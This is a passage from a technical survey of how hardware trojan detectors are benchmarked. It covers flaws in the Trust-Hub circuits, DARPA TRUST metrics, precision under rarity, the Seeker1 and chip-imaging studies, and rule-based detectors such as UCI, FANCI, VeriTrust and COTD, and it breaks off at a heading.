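Krieg's judgment that AES-T2300 to T2800 are not malicious is open to dispute. These trojans flip the lowest bit of the encrypted output, and he could not see what an attacker would gain from that. But one wrong bit in an encrypted block can scramble the whole block when the recipient decrypts it, and his definition of harm includes damage to data. Counting the six circuits as malicious would not change the total, because they also fail on stealthiness.

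### How each defect affects a score

Obvious traces of the planted trojans raise detection rates. A script that compared a design's files, modules and connections with those of its clean version would catch all 28 AES circuits, over a third of Krieg's sample, without analyzing any logic. Detectors that read source code can also detect names such as Trojan_Trigger, which a real attacker would not leave in. Researchers who work with netlists can remove the names, but the extra connections remain.

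A trigger that cannot fire lowers the score of any method that runs the circuit and looks for wrong behavior. If the triggers in the 20 netlists that fail on correctness alone can never fire, such a method could find at most 62 of the 82 trojans, or 76 percent. The same defect makes a trojan unusually easy to find for a detector that searches for logic that never becomes active, because a long enough test might activate a working trigger but can never activate an impossible one.

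If a trigger is always on, running the circuit reveals the payload's activity immediately, but a search for inactive logic has no dormant trigger to find. The trigger in AES-T800 is rarely active in the RTL code but always active in the netlist that Krieg produced, so a detector's result may depend on which version the researcher used.

When synthesis removes a trojan entirely, the researcher is left with a clean circuit labeled "infected". The scoring then counts a correct negative as a miss and a false alarm as a success. Suppose all 36 circuits that fail on persistence had lost their trojans completely. A detector that found 90 percent of the trojans in the other 46 and flagged none of the 36 would score 50 percent. The real effect should be smaller, since some of these circuits keep part of the trojan, as AES-T800 did. Detectors that read RTL code avoid this problem because they examine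 the design before synthesis, but they get credit for finding trojans that would never reach a chip.

Faults in the host distort the count of false alarms. A detector that compares behavior with the specification should flag the trojan-free version of a faulty serial port, but the researcher would record this correct finding as a false alarm. Mistakes in the documentation can also mislead researchers. Slayback found that the trigger of RS232-T600 waits for four bytes in a row and that the documentation gives the wrong third byte, so anyone who tried the documented sequence would conclude that the trojan was broken.

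The same defect can raise one detector's published detection rate and lower another's, so no single correction works for every detector. Readers can exclude the defective circuits and recalculate the rate only if results are published for each circuit.

### The earlier naval thesis

Eight years before the audit, Slayback's master's thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School covered 46 of the 92 trojans then on the site. He wanted to know whether a computer scientist with little training in electronics could get them running, which often required repairs. The RS232 files in RTL code referred to a folder on their authors' computer. All four BasicRSA circuits had a typo that left the output undefined in his simulator. In AES-T300, someone had put a binary number in quotation marks, so the tools read it as text and loaded the code for the character "0" instead.

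He had the most trouble with the serial-port netlists. They depend on a commercial gate library that his software, Xilinx's Vivado, did not include, so he wrote a substitute. Vivado then removed most of each circuit during synthesis, including the trojan, and he could not trigger any of the eleven trojans in simulation.

This part of his evidence is weak because his substitute library has a fault of its own. The flip-flop it describes for the netlists he studied updates twice per clock cycle in simulation, but a synthesis tool would build it as logic with no memory. That probably explains why so much of the circuit disappeared. Krieg later found the same kind of mismatch between simulation and synthesis in the AES trojans. Slayback's finding about the four contradictory triggers doesn't depend on the library, because he traced their gates by hand.

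The two studies support each other less directly than the shared circuit names suggest. Each serial-port download contains two versions of the circuit, one for a 180-nanometer manufacturing process and one for a 90-nanometer process. Slayback studied the 180-nanometer versions because the 90-nanometer ones did not match the documentation and some of their trojans could not control their intended outputs. Krieg used a 90-nanometer library, so he presumably tested the other versions. Both had trouble with the triggers, but probably in different files.

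Krieg and Slayback disagree about whether the serial ports in RTL code work. Krieg says the host circuit cannot send data at all, but he gives no details. Slayback simulated the transmitter and reported that the trojan in RS232-T600 altered the bytes the transmitter sent. If the host does work, up to nine more circuits could pass the audit, for a total of twelve.

Krieg's audit lists RS232-T200 as persistent, which seems too favorable. The trojan's trigger needs a counter that stops at 8 to reach 15, nothing uses its payload, and Vivado deleted it. Krieg's text and table also conflict in places. He writes that most of the MC8051 trojans survive synthesis, but his table lists only three of the seven as persistent. Errors like these could change the verdict on individual circuits, but they are unlikely to change the finding that most of the suite has serious defects.

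### Whether the standard is fair

Shakya and colleagues built the suite to compare detectors, not to meet Krieg's threat model, and some features that he counts as defects are useful for their purpose. A trojan in a separate, clearly named file is easy to study, to reuse in another host and to mark as the right answer when scoring a detector. Partly for this reason, Slayback rated the AES circuits the best in his sample for newcomers, although all of them fail the audit. He also wanted future benchmarks to keep the trigger and payload in separate modules.

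The Capacitance output of AES-T800 is another example. Slayback explains that the payload copies each leaked bit onto eight wires to imitate an electrical load, whose power consumption an attacker could measure. RTL code cannot directly describe such a load. The output would obviously expose the trojan in a purchased block, but it is a reasonable substitute for the load when testing power measurements.

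Detectors that analyze how a netlist's gates connect do not need a working trigger either, because a dead trigger's gates are still in the netlist. All 22 sampled netlists with hosts other than AES pass the persistence test, so they can at least be used to check whether a detector recognizes the gates the builders added.

That is still an easier task than recognizing a real attacker's gates. An attacker would make sure the trigger fires, which limits the nets the trigger can combine. A careful attacker also wouldn't connect both inputs of a gate to the same signal and leave another wire dangling, as many of these netlists do. A detector that has learned such oddities may do worse on a trojan that works. The 3.7 percent is best understood as the share of trojans that could pass for a real attack hidden in a purchased block. The share usable for testing some detector is larger and depends on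 the detector.

Publishing each trojan in two forms, a labeled one for study and a disguised one for testing, could meet both needs. Krieg similarly suggests that some benchmarks should be black boxes whose contents the tester does not know. He also wants each benchmark to come with a testbench that demonstrates the attack, similar to the automatic validity checks in some newer suites.

### Repairs

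Krieg called for a thorough review of the suite, or at least documentation of every known limitation. He warned that some researchers may have to repeat their experiments on corrected circuits, and announced a series of blog posts with detailed reports and scripts for each benchmark. It is unclear whether the suite's maintainers had corrected the circuits by late 2026.

Researchers can repair their own copies. For AES-T800, this would mean rewriting the trigger with flip-flops, moving the trojan inside the original module and giving the payload a way to leak the key without an extra output. Slayback published his gate libraries and three testbenches for others to use. But private repairs undermine the purpose of a common suite, because two papers may then report AES-T800 results for different circuits.

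## Counting detections and false alarms

A detector that flags every circuit will find every trojan, so a detection rate means little without the false-alarm rate. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the Pentagon, made an early attempt to set targets for both rates with its TRUST in Integrated Circuits program. The program awarded its first contracts in late 2007.

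### The TRUST program

The US military buys most of its chips from commercial suppliers, many of which manufacture abroad. According to Defense One's *Building trust into integrated circuits* (2008), DARPA wanted to give military buyers a number for how far they could trust a chip, to consider alongside cost and availability. Dean Collins, deputy director of the DARPA office in charge, told the magazine that an attacker could do "very interesting things" with 1,000 extra transistors, which would probably go unnoticed among a billion.

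Wilt, Meitzler and DeVale (2008), in *Metrics for TRUST in Integrated Circuits*, based this number on a detection rate for the parts of a chip that an attacker has changed and a false-alarm rate for the unchanged parts. They did not estimate the likelihood of an attack, because they assumed that a hostile state already had access to the design and the factory. They also gave no weight to a supplier's good record, since an attacker might change only one design out of many.

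DARPA's *TRUST* explains that the program treated any change to a chip as something to detect, whether or not the change formed a trojan. Testers therefore did not have to guess what a trojan would look like, but they needed a trusted reference from before untrusted parties handled the design.

The program separated the people who built detectors from the people who tested them. Collins (2008), in *Trust in Integrated Circuits*, lists three government teams. MIT Lincoln Laboratory led the red team, which played the attacker. The University of Southern California made the test articles, the chips and design files that all contractors had to examine. Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory handled the metrics. Raytheon and other contractors developed the detection methods. In academic research, by contrast, the same people often build a detector, choose its test circuits and decide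 how to score it.

The contractors faced go/no-go targets at the end of each of three one-year phases. In the first phase, a method had to detect 90 percent of the changed transistors if the foundry was untrusted. The target was also 90 percent for the design of programmable chips, whose logic the customer loads after manufacture, and 80 percent for the design of custom chips. In all three cases, the method could flag at most one unchanged transistor in 1,000. It had to examine 100,000 transistors in 480 hours, counting human and machine time. Later phases required more detections and fewer false alarms on larger chips in less time.

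Wilt and colleagues also calculated how large a test must be to show that a method meets such targets. Suppose a method wrongly flags one unchanged transistor in 1,000. The chance that it flags none of *N* unchanged transistors is 0.999<sup>*N*</sup>, which falls below 10 percent at *N* = 2,302. A test with fewer unchanged transistors can't show with 90 percent confidence that the false-alarm rate is below one in 1,000, even if it produces no false alarms. A method that gives only one result per chip would need 2,302 clean chips to show the same thing.

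To show a detection rate of 90 percent, again with 90 percent confidence, a method must find every changed transistor in a set of at least 21, or 913 in a set of 1,000. The Trust-Hub netlists described earlier contain between 2 and 46 trojan gates each, so finding every gate in one of the smaller trojans is very weak evidence of a high detection rate.

DARPA does not seem to have published detection rates from any phase. Infowarrior's *The Hunt for the Kill Switch*, an excerpt from a 2008 IEEE Spectrum article, reports that three contractors received copies of a chip with unspecified malicious circuitry that January and had to find as many of the insertions as they could. Defense Industry Daily's *Secure Semiconductors* lists further contracts for Raytheon, for the second phase in December 2008 and the third in February 2010. These contracts suggest that the early results satisfied DARPA,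 but outsiders can't tell how close the methods came to their targets.

The program's tools may also have missed some kinds of change. Tatum's master's thesis at the Air Force Institute of Technology, *Exploration of Digital Circuits and Transistor-Level Testing in the DARPA TRUST Program* (2015), compared netlists extracted from the schematics and layouts of a few small gates. He concluded that the program's checks overlooked parasitic capacitance, the unwanted storage of charge in a chip's wiring, and did not test effectively for faults in long or wide wires. Either problem can make a chip fail. Because the circuits were so small, the thesis doesn't show how much this matters in practice, but Trust-Hub's EthernetMAC10GE-T100 does contain a trojan of this kind, an overly wide wire.

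### Trading one error for the other

Many detectors give each gate or design a score for how suspicious it looks. The researcher then chooses a threshold and flags everything that scores above it. A lower threshold catches more trojans but also raises more false alarms.

Researchers show this trade-off with a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate at every threshold. The curve starts where the detector flags nothing and both rates are zero, and it ends where the detector flags everything and both are 100 percent. Random guessing gives a straight line between these two points, because it flags trojans and clean gates at the same rate. A good detector's curve rises steeply at the start, because the detector finds most trojans at thresholds that raise few false alarms.

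A published detection rate and false-alarm rate together give one point on this curve. If one detector finds 95 percent of trojan gates at a false-alarm rate of 5 percent and another finds 80 percent at a rate of 1 percent, neither is clearly better, and both results could even come from the same detector at two thresholds.

### What rarity does to precision

The ROC curve leaves out how rare trojans are, and precision depends heavily on that. If a share *π* of all gates belongs to a trojan, and a detector has detection rate *d* and false-alarm rate *f*, then

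precision = *πd* / (*πd* + (1 − *π*)*f*).

In a circuit of 10,000 gates, 20 of which belong to a trojan, a detector with a 90 percent detection rate would flag 18 of the 20. If its false-alarm rate were 1 percent, it would also flag about 100 of the 9,980 clean gates. Only 18 of its about 118 flags would be correct, a precision of about 15 percent. The table shows the same imaginary detector at three thresholds.

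| Threshold | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 50% | 0.1% | 10 | 10 | 50% |
| Medium | 90% | 1% | 18 | 100 | 15% |
| Low | 95% | 10% | 19 | 998 | 2% |

To reach 90 percent precision while still finding 18 of the 20 trojan gates, the detector could wrongly flag at most two clean gates, or about one in 5,000. Accuracy, the share of all gates classified correctly, does not show this problem, because a detector that flags nothing is still 99.8 percent accurate on this circuit.

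The first-phase targets of TRUST had the same weakness. If 21 of a chip's 100,000 transistors had been changed, a method that just met the 90 percent target would flag about 19 of them and 100 unchanged ones. It would pass even though five out of six flags were wrong.

A well-known detector by Hasegawa and colleagues shows this effect in a real test. It uses a support vector machine, a program that learns a boundary between two groups from labeled examples. For each net, the program receives five numbers that describe the surrounding circuit, such as the distance to the nearest flip-flop and to the circuit's inputs and outputs. Hasegawa and colleagues reported a recall of 82.6 percent on Trust-Hub circuits. In 2026, *Explainability Methods for Hardware Trojan Detection* used their published counts to calculate a precision of 5.13 percent, which means about 19 out of 20 flags were wrong. On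 average, the detector flagged about 50.5 percent of the clean part of a circuit.

These figures aren't fully consistent. The netlists in the 2026 paper have 158 clean gates for every trojan gate. At that ratio, a recall of 82.6 percent and a false-alarm rate of 50.5 percent would give a precision of only about 1 percent. A precision of 5.13 percent would require about 30 clean gates per trojan gate. Hasegawa and colleagues may have used a different mix of circuits, or the averages may give a small serial port as much weight as a circuit many times its size. In either case, the detector would flag about half the circuit for an engineer to check.

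The 2026 paper also rebuilt this detector and compared it with two newer ones, XGBoost and random forest, which combine many simple decision trees. All three used the same five numbers for each net as input. The test covered 11,392 gates, of which 72 belonged to trojans. The counts below follow from the published rates.

| Detector | Trojan gates found, of 72 | Clean gates flagged | Recall | Precision |
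|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine, rebuilt | 51 | 399 | 70.8% | 11.3% |
| XGBoost | 50 | 54 | 69.4% | 48.1% |
| Random forest | 38 | 27 | 52.8% | 58.5% |

XGBoost is better than the support vector machine here, since it found almost as many trojan gates with about a seventh of the false alarms. Random forest raised half as many false alarms as XGBoost but missed 12 more trojan gates, so the choice between them depends on whether missed gates or false alarms do more harm. All three had trained on other gates from the same circuits, which probably improved their scores.

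### Gates and whole designs

An engineer who wants to remove a trojan needs to know which gates to look at, while a buyer deciding whether to accept a chip needs one verdict on the whole design. The same test can give very different scores for these two purposes.

Collins (2007), in *DARPA “TRUST in IC’s” Effort*, illustrates this with a chip of a million transistors, two of which are malicious and sit inside an adder circuit. A test of individual transistors finds one of the two and wrongly flags four others, for a detection rate of 50 percent and a false-alarm rate of four in a million. Another test shows only that the adder, which has 2,048 transistors, does not work properly. If all 2,048 count as flagged, the detection rate is 100 percent, but there are 2,046 false alarms, or about two per 1,000 transistors. That false-alarm rate would exceed the limit TRUST later set, even though the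 test correctly identifies the adder as the location of the trojan.

The simplest way to turn flags on gates into a verdict on a design is to reject any design with at least one flag. At a false-alarm rate of 1 percent per gate, a clean design of 10,000 gates would have about 100 flags, so the buyer would reject practically every design. To reject only 1 percent of clean designs of this size, the detector could wrongly flag only about one gate in a million, assuming its errors are independent.

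The same rule makes trojans easier to catch, because one flag on any of their gates is enough. A detector that finds 20 percent of trojan gates would catch a 20-gate trojan 99 percent of the time if it found each gate independently. Its detections probably aren't independent, since the gates of one trojan often have similar surroundings, and a detector that misses one may miss them all. Wilt and colleagues make a similar point about combining two methods that each find 90 percent of changes. Together the methods will find 99 percent if their misses are unrelated, but only 90 percent if they miss the same changes.

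Scores for whole designs also depend on how many of the designs are infected. *Explainability Methods for Hardware Trojan Detection* describes HT-Pred, a system by Rathor and Rastogi that classifies entire circuits with 98.95 percent accuracy. Such tests typically use about equal numbers of infected and clean circuits. If HT-Pred had the same error rate on both kinds, and one in 1,000 purchased designs contained a trojan, only about 9 percent of the designs it flagged would be infected. The true share of infected designs is unknown and could be far lower, which would reduce the precision further.

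### Why a suite needs clean circuits

Researchers can count false alarms per gate using only infected circuits, because most of the gates in them are clean. But they need clean designs to measure how often a detector wrongly rejects a whole design. Trust-Hub has fewer clean designs than infected ones, because many trojans share a host circuit. Its documentation also identifies every trojan, so researchers can adjust a detector until it finds them all.

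Sarihi, Patooghy and colleagues (2024), in *The Seeker's Dilemma*, compare detecting trojans in practice to a game of hide-and-seek in which the seeker doesn't know whether anyone is hiding. Their test suite, Seeker1, therefore contains both infected and clean circuits, and they keep secret which are which. Researchers submit their detector's verdicts to a judge, who tells them how many were correct and how many were incorrect. The team proposes that several research groups run such suites, score submissions once a month to prevent repeated guessing, and publish the answers after three years.

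Seeker1 starts from eight small public circuits that have no memory elements. For each circuit, the researchers took 100 infected versions from a program that inserts trojans automatically. They restructured these with ABC, an open-source tool that rewrites a circuit without changing its function. For example, "A or B" is equivalent to "not (not-A and not-B)", so ABC can replace an OR gate with an AND gate and inverters. It can also shorten long chains of gates or replace groups of gates with smaller ones. The researchers used 18 combinations of such steps and restructured the clean circuits in the same 18 ways, so that a detector couldn't recognize the infected circuits by the restructuring alone.

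The restructuring had a large effect on HW2VEC, a tool that converts a circuit into a graph and classifies it with a neural network. The researchers trained it on 26 infected and 11 clean designs, mostly from Trust-Hub. It detected nearly 100 percent of the infected circuits before restructuring and between 0 and 80 percent afterwards, depending on the host and the restructuring method. When the researchers added 16 clean circuits to the training set, the range fell to between 0 and 20 percent, but the tool also raised fewer false alarms.

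If the test had included no clean circuits, the extra training data would seem only to have made HW2VEC worse. The false alarms show that the tool had also become less likely to label any circuit infected, much as if someone had raised its threshold. The near-perfect score before restructuring is doubtful too. Sarihi and colleagues found that a straight line on a plot of the circuits' features could separate the infected circuits from the clean ones, so HW2VEC may have recognized the way the insertion program wrote its files rather than the trojans.

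They also tested two sets of input patterns, RL_HT_DETECT and DETERRENT, that other programs had produced to trigger trojans. An engineer feeds these inputs to the suspect circuit and compares its outputs with those of a trusted reference. Restructuring preserves the circuit's function, so it doesn't affect this comparison, and a clean circuit never raises a false alarm.

To rank the detectors, the researchers calculate a confidence value from the false-alarm rate *f* and the miss rate *m*:

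confidence = (1 − *f*) / (1/*α* + *m*).

Here *α* is how many times worse the user considers a missed trojan than a false alarm. With *α* = 10, a perfect detector scores 10. RL_HT_DETECT averaged 5.55 and DETERRENT 1.31, while HW2VEC averaged 3.33 with the smaller training set and 1.66 with the larger one. DETERRENT's result is poor, since a detector that never flags anything would score 0.91. The formula doesn't account for how rare trojans are. A detector that finds every trojan but rejects 10 percent of clean designs would score 9 out of 10, even if trojans were so rare that nearly all the designs it rejected were clean.

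Seeker1 is better as an example of how to score detectors than as a model of realistic chips. Its hosts are tiny and have no memory, so they cannot hold trojans that count events or wait for a sequence of inputs. The 144 restructured clean circuits come from only eight designs, so they give little evidence about false alarms on other hosts. HW2VEC raised many false alarms on 19 clean circuits added from another public collection, whichever of the two training sets it used.

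### Four chips under the microscope

Puschner, Moos and colleagues (2023) ran the most detailed public test with a trusted reference. In *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, they compared electron-microscope images of four real chips with the chips' layouts. Each chip came from a different generation of manufacturing technology (90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometers), with smaller features in each newer generation.

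According to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips*, Thorben Moos had designed the chips during his doctoral research, and they were finished before the experiment began. Since he could not add trojans to them, he changed the layout files instead. For the detector, this is equivalent to a foundry departing from the layout. He made ten changes to each chip's layout, at random positions. In four places, the chip had a working cell where the layout showed a filler cell, which only takes up space. In the other six, the chip and the layout had different working cells. The blue team, which had to find the changes, did not know where they were.

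The blue team milled and etched the silicon off the back of each chip until the lowest layer was visible. It took thousands of images, stitched them together and aligned them with the layout. Software then cut out an image of each cell. To find added cells, the software searched the supposed filler cells for vias, the small metal connections that appear as bright dots in a working cell. To find replaced cells, it compared each cell with another that had the same label in the layout.

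| Chip | Cells examined | Added cells found, of 4 | Replaced cells found, of 6 | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 4 | 6 | 136 | 6.8% |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 4 | 6 | 6 | 62.5% |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 4 | 6 | 15 | 40.0% |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 4 | 3 | 360 | 1.9% |

The team found 37 of the 40 changes and missed three replaced cells on the 28-nanometer chip. It raised 517 false alarms among 3.4 million cells, or about one in 6,600, but changed cells were so rare that only 6.7 percent of the flags were correct. Low precision matters less here than in a search through a netlist because an analyst can check a flag by looking at one cell's picture. Dust and debris affected 161 of the falsely flagged cells, and a cleaner laboratory could avoid many of these false alarms.

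Taking the images and running the software took between 26 and 58 hours per chip. In 2008 Collins told Defense One that companies could already take a chip apart and identify everything in it, but that this might take six months. The comparison is rough because Puschner and colleagues examined only the lowest layer of each chip, over an area of one to two square millimeters. Their images would not have shown changes to the wiring above that layer.

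Ten changes per chip are also too few for firm conclusions. Finding ten out of ten shows with 90 percent confidence only that the detection rate is above 81 percent, by the formula Wilt and colleagues devised for TRUST. The changes were random as well, whereas a real attacker would choose changes carefully.

Dorschel and colleagues examined this weakness with the same images. They averaged up to 50 examples of each type of cell to get a clean pattern of its vias, and flagged a cell if the pattern of another type clearly fitted it better. This method found all 24 replaced cells, including the three that the blue team had missed. It cut the false alarms for replaced cells from 136 to 30 on the 90-nanometer chip and from 343 to 91 on the 28-nanometer chip. But false alarms rose from 6 to more than 5,000 on the 65-nanometer chip, because the software misidentified bright spots in the images as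 vias.

They then tested swaps between cells that look alike, as an attacker might choose. On the 90-nanometer chip, their method could not reliably distinguish the most similar pair, an XOR gate and its inverse. On the 28-nanometer chip, it missed a large share of swaps for five pairs with identical via patterns. So although the method had found every random replacement, it could miss most of the swaps a careful attacker would make.

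Designers can prevent this by not using the look-alike cells. When Dorschel and colleagues excluded the nine cell types in the five look-alike 28-nanometer pairs from a small processor, its area grew by only 0.013 percent. An attacker could still insert one of the excluded cells, but that cell would no longer resemble the one it replaced.

### What a trusted reference can and cannot show

A detector with a trusted reference can look for differences from it without any theory of how trojans behave. It can find a trojan whose trigger never fires during testing, and even one with no trigger. It may also find changes that no attacker made. Wilt and colleagues note that foundries routinely add or remove small pieces of metal to improve manufacturing, and that layout software adds gates to strengthen signals. The detector has to ignore these expected differences but still catch a trojan disguised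 as one of them.

A match between the chip images and the original layout shows only that nobody made a visible change between the two, not that the layout itself is clean. Puschner and colleagues assume that the layout contains no trojans. If a vendor had hidden one in the RTL code of a purchased block, synthesis would have carried it into the layout, the foundry would have built it, and the images would still match.

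Destructive tests also make the examined chip unusable, because they remove its silicon, so the buyer has to assume that the remaining chips are identical to it. One of the main technical challenges Collins listed for TRUST was checking whether all chips on a single wafer are identical.

The problem is hardest for purchased blocks, where the only independent reference may be a written specification. In 2008 Collins suggested running a design through tools from different vendors and comparing the results. This could expose a corrupted tool, but not a trojan already in the block's code, which would appear in every version.

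Researchers can use Trust-Hub's clean hosts as trusted references, but detectors meant for the buyer of a block have to work from the suspect design alone.

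## Detectors that search for rarely used logic

A buyer who has only the suspect design can still look for logic that has little or no effect during testing, since a trojan has to stay inactive until its trigger fires. Between 2010 and 2017, researchers built four well-known detectors on this idea: UCI, FANCI, VeriTrust and COTD. Each follows a fixed rule, unlike detectors that learn from labeled circuits. All four found every trojan in their developers' own tests, but researchers who knew the rules soon built trojans that three of the detectors missed.

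### UCI

Chip companies already measure code coverage, the share of lines that run during tests. A line that never runs is an obvious place to look for a trojan. But this check would miss the altered line in the encryption block described earlier, which runs in every test without ever outputting the key. *Overcoming an Untrusted Computing Base* (Hicks, Finnicum and colleagues, 2010) therefore proposed Unused Circuit Identification (UCI), which checks whether logic affects any values instead of whether it runs.

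UCI needs the RTL code and a set of tests. It first lists every pair of signals in which data flows from one to the other, directly or through other signals. It then simulates the tests and compares the two signals in each pair at every clock tick, allowing for delays in registers. If they ever differ, the logic between them must have changed the value, so UCI drops the pair. It flags the remaining pairs, in which a plain wire could replace the logic between the two signals without changing any test result.

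In the encryption block, data flows to the output from both the secret key and the correctly encrypted result. The first test almost certainly produces an output that differs from the key, so UCI drops the pair of key and output. The output equals the encrypted result unless somebody tries the attacker's chosen number, so that pair remains. UCI then flags the logic between the two, which is the switch that the attacker added.

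Hicks and colleagues, including King, tried UCI on three backdoors in the core of Leon3, the processor that King and others had modified in 2008. The table shows how many pairs remained suspicious as the researchers added tests.

| Backdoor | All pairs | After Leon3's own tests | After adding official SPARC tests | After adding five custom tests | Final pairs that belong to the backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
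| Switches a program to privileged mode | 3,046 | 103 | 87 | 39 | 1 |
| Gives a program access to any memory | 3,098 | 110 | 94 | 46 | 8 |
| Runs the attacker's hidden code | 3,051 | 103 | 87 | 39 | 1 |

UCI flagged all three backdoors, along with 38 harmless pairs each time. That is only about 1.2 percent of the harmless pairs, but for two of the backdoors, just one flag in 39 was correct. The number of false alarms is the same in each row because the host is the same, so the three rows amount to one measurement of it.

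Hicks and colleagues could tolerate this precision because they did not plan for an engineer to check the flags. Their system, BlueChip, replaces all flagged logic with wires and interrupts the processor whenever the removed logic would have made a difference. Software then computes the current instruction's result in another way. BlueChip blocked all three backdoors and slowed programs by less than 2 percent on average. However, the processor could not resume normal work after an attempt to use the memory backdoor.

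### FANCI

UCI depends on good tests. Purchased blocks often come without any, and a dishonest vendor could supply tests that help a trojan escape detection. *Producing Trustworthy Hardware Using Untrusted Components, Personnel and Resources* (Waksman, 2014) describes a detector that needs only the netlist. Waksman and two colleagues at Columbia University had published it in 2013 as FANCI, short for Functional Analysis for Nearly-unused Circuit Identification.

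FANCI measures how much influence each input has on each wire that depends on it. This control value is the share of settings of the other inputs for which flipping the input changes the wire:

control value = (settings in which the flip changes the wire) / (all settings of the other inputs).

An AND gate with eight inputs outputs 1 only when all eight are 1, so flipping any one input changes the output only if the other seven are all 1. Those seven inputs have 2<sup>7</sup> = 128 possible settings, and only one meets this condition, so each input has a control value of 1/128, or about 0.0078. In an XOR gate, every flip changes the output, so each control value is 1. An AND gate with *n* inputs has control values of 1/2<sup>*n*−1</sup>, and a comparator that checks for one particular 128-bit number has control values of 1/2<sup>127</sup>.

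Trying every setting would take far too long for a wire with many inputs, so FANCI tries a random sample, usually of 32,768 settings. It then combines a wire's control values into one score and flags the wire if the score is below a threshold. Waksman tested four ways of scoring:

- the median of the control values;
- their mean;
- a combined test that flags a wire only if both the median and the mean are low;
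- triviality, the share of settings in which the wire carries a 1 (or, equally, a 0), which is 1/256 for the AND gate.

The original FANCI paper suggested a threshold of 0.001. At that threshold, with either the mean or the median, FANCI would not flag the eight-input AND gate but would flag an eleven-input one, whose control values are 1/1,024.

Waksman's example of a multiplexer, a switch that passes on one of several data inputs, shows why the choice of score matters. In an ordinary multiplexer with four data inputs and two selection inputs, the control values are 0.25 for each data input and 0.5 for each selection input. His malicious version adds 64 selection inputs that matter only when they match a secret key, so their control values are close to zero. The median therefore falls to almost zero, but the mean falls only from 0.33 to about 0.03 because the six ordinary inputs still raise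 it. FANCI can still catch this trojan with the mean because it also scores the wires inside the circuit, including the one that signals a match with the key.

Waksman ran FANCI on 18 Trust-Hub circuits: eleven serial ports, three circuits built on s35932, three on s38417 and one on s15850. All four scores flagged at least one wire of every trojan. The false-alarm rate was about 8 percent of wires in the serial ports and below 1 percent in the larger circuits, because the number of false alarms stayed roughly constant as circuits grew. An engineer would have to review the flagged wires in every design, clean or not, which is practical if they make up 1 percent of the circuit.

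This perfect detection rate is weaker evidence than it seems. Krieg later found no input that would fire the triggers in the netlists based on the host circuits s35932 and s38417, which account for six of the 18 circuits. Waksman also notes that some serial-port triggers fire as often as once in a million random inputs, so ordinary tests would have a good chance of finding them.

### VeriTrust

*VeriTrust* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2013) divides trojans into two types. A bug-based trojan replaces part of the circuit's normal function, so ordinary tests are likely to find it. A parasite-based trojan leaves the normal function intact and adds malicious behavior. Almost all published trojans are parasite-based, and VeriTrust searches only for these.

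Like UCI, VeriTrust needs tests as well as the design, which may be RTL code or a netlist. It examines the logic that feeds each flip-flop and circuit output. Its tracer records which combinations of values reach this logic during the tests. Its checker treats the results of all other combinations as unknown, then looks for inputs that aren't needed to explain the recorded results and flags them as possible parts of a trigger.

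Suppose an output normally equals *a* AND *b*, but a trojan changes it when two other inputs, *t*<sub>1</sub> and *t*<sub>2</sub>, are both 1. The four inputs have 16 combinations, and the tests cover the 12 that do not activate the trigger. Each of *t*<sub>1</sub> and *t*<sub>2</sub> is 1 in some of these tests, so both look used. But in all 12 the output can be computed from *a* and *b* alone, so the checker flags *t*<sub>1</sub> and *t*<sub>2</sub>.

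UCI can catch or miss the same trojan depending on how the attacker wrote it. Zhang and colleagues argued that VeriTrust does not have this weakness, because rewriting a circuit does not change which combinations of inputs produce malicious results. They offered a proof that VeriTrust would always detect parasite-based trojans, and VeriTrust found every trojan in their experiments. If incomplete tests never show the effect of a legitimate input, VeriTrust falsely flags it, and an engineer has to work out what the input is for.

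### COTD

Hassan Salmani, who had helped devise the method for placing trojans in the Trust-Hub netlists, published the detector COTD in 2017. It needs only a netlist and uses two measures from factory testing. Controllability is roughly the number of signals an engineer must set to force a net to a given value. Observability is roughly the number needed to make the net's value visible at an output. High numbers mean a net is hard to control or observe.

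Each input of the circuit has a controllability of 1, and each gate adds 1. Forcing the output of the eight-input AND gate to 1 requires setting all eight inputs to 1, which gives 8 + 1 = 9. Forcing it to 0 requires setting only one input to 0, which gives 1 + 1 = 2. To observe one input at the output, an engineer must set the other seven to 1, which gives 7 + 1 = 8.

COTD calculates these numbers for every net and plots each net as a point. A clustering program then groups points that lie close together, without labeled examples or a threshold chosen by hand. Most nets in an ordinary circuit are fairly easy to control and observe, and COTD flags the groups that lie far from these nets.

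Salmani reported that COTD found every trojan gate in his tests on Trust-Hub netlists, with no false alarms, in under 14 seconds per circuit. The test circuits suited this method, however, because their builders chose rarely switching nets for triggers, and those nets are usually hard to force to one of their two values. Clean designs can also contain logic that is hard to control, such as wide comparators, so COTD may raise false alarms on larger host circuits.

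### The circuits UCI missed

A year after UCI appeared, two of its developers, Hicks and King, helped defeat it. *Defeating UCI* (Sturton, Hicks and colleagues, 2011) describes a program that systematically searched very small circuits for ones that behave normally in tests and contain a hidden trigger, but give UCI nothing to flag. It found 2,317 such circuits, which together compute 75 different functions. The researchers limited the circuit size and running time, so both numbers are lower bounds.

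They then rebuilt the Leon3 backdoor that switches a program to privileged mode, one of the three that UCI had caught. The new version did the same thing and made the processor's code only 12 lines longer. The processor passed the official SPARC certification tests and ran Linux, and an ordinary program could use the backdoor to gain full privileges. UCI did not flag the backdoor, and none of its false alarms covered the same logic.

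UCI missed the backdoor only after Sturton and colleagues added an instruction to the set of tests, although their threat model says that the attacker cannot change the tests. They argue, plausibly, that a slightly different backdoor would have made this addition unnecessary, but they did not build one.

The study also found that UCI misses more trojans when it is given more tests, because each new test can remove pairs from the list of suspects but never add any. In the earlier experiment, more tests cut the list for two of the backdoors from 103 pairs to 39, which seemed like progress because the backdoors stayed on the list. But more tests mean fewer detections as well as fewer false alarms, so the number of tests works like the threshold in other detectors. More tests also raise the chance of triggering the trojan directly, but an attacker can make that chance negligible with a rare enough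 trigger.

Sturton and colleagues considered several natural repairs to UCI, such as analyzing the circuit in terms of simpler gates, and found circuits that defeated each one. They concluded that future detectors should state which class of malicious circuits they cover and explain why that class includes every attack that matters.

### DeTrust

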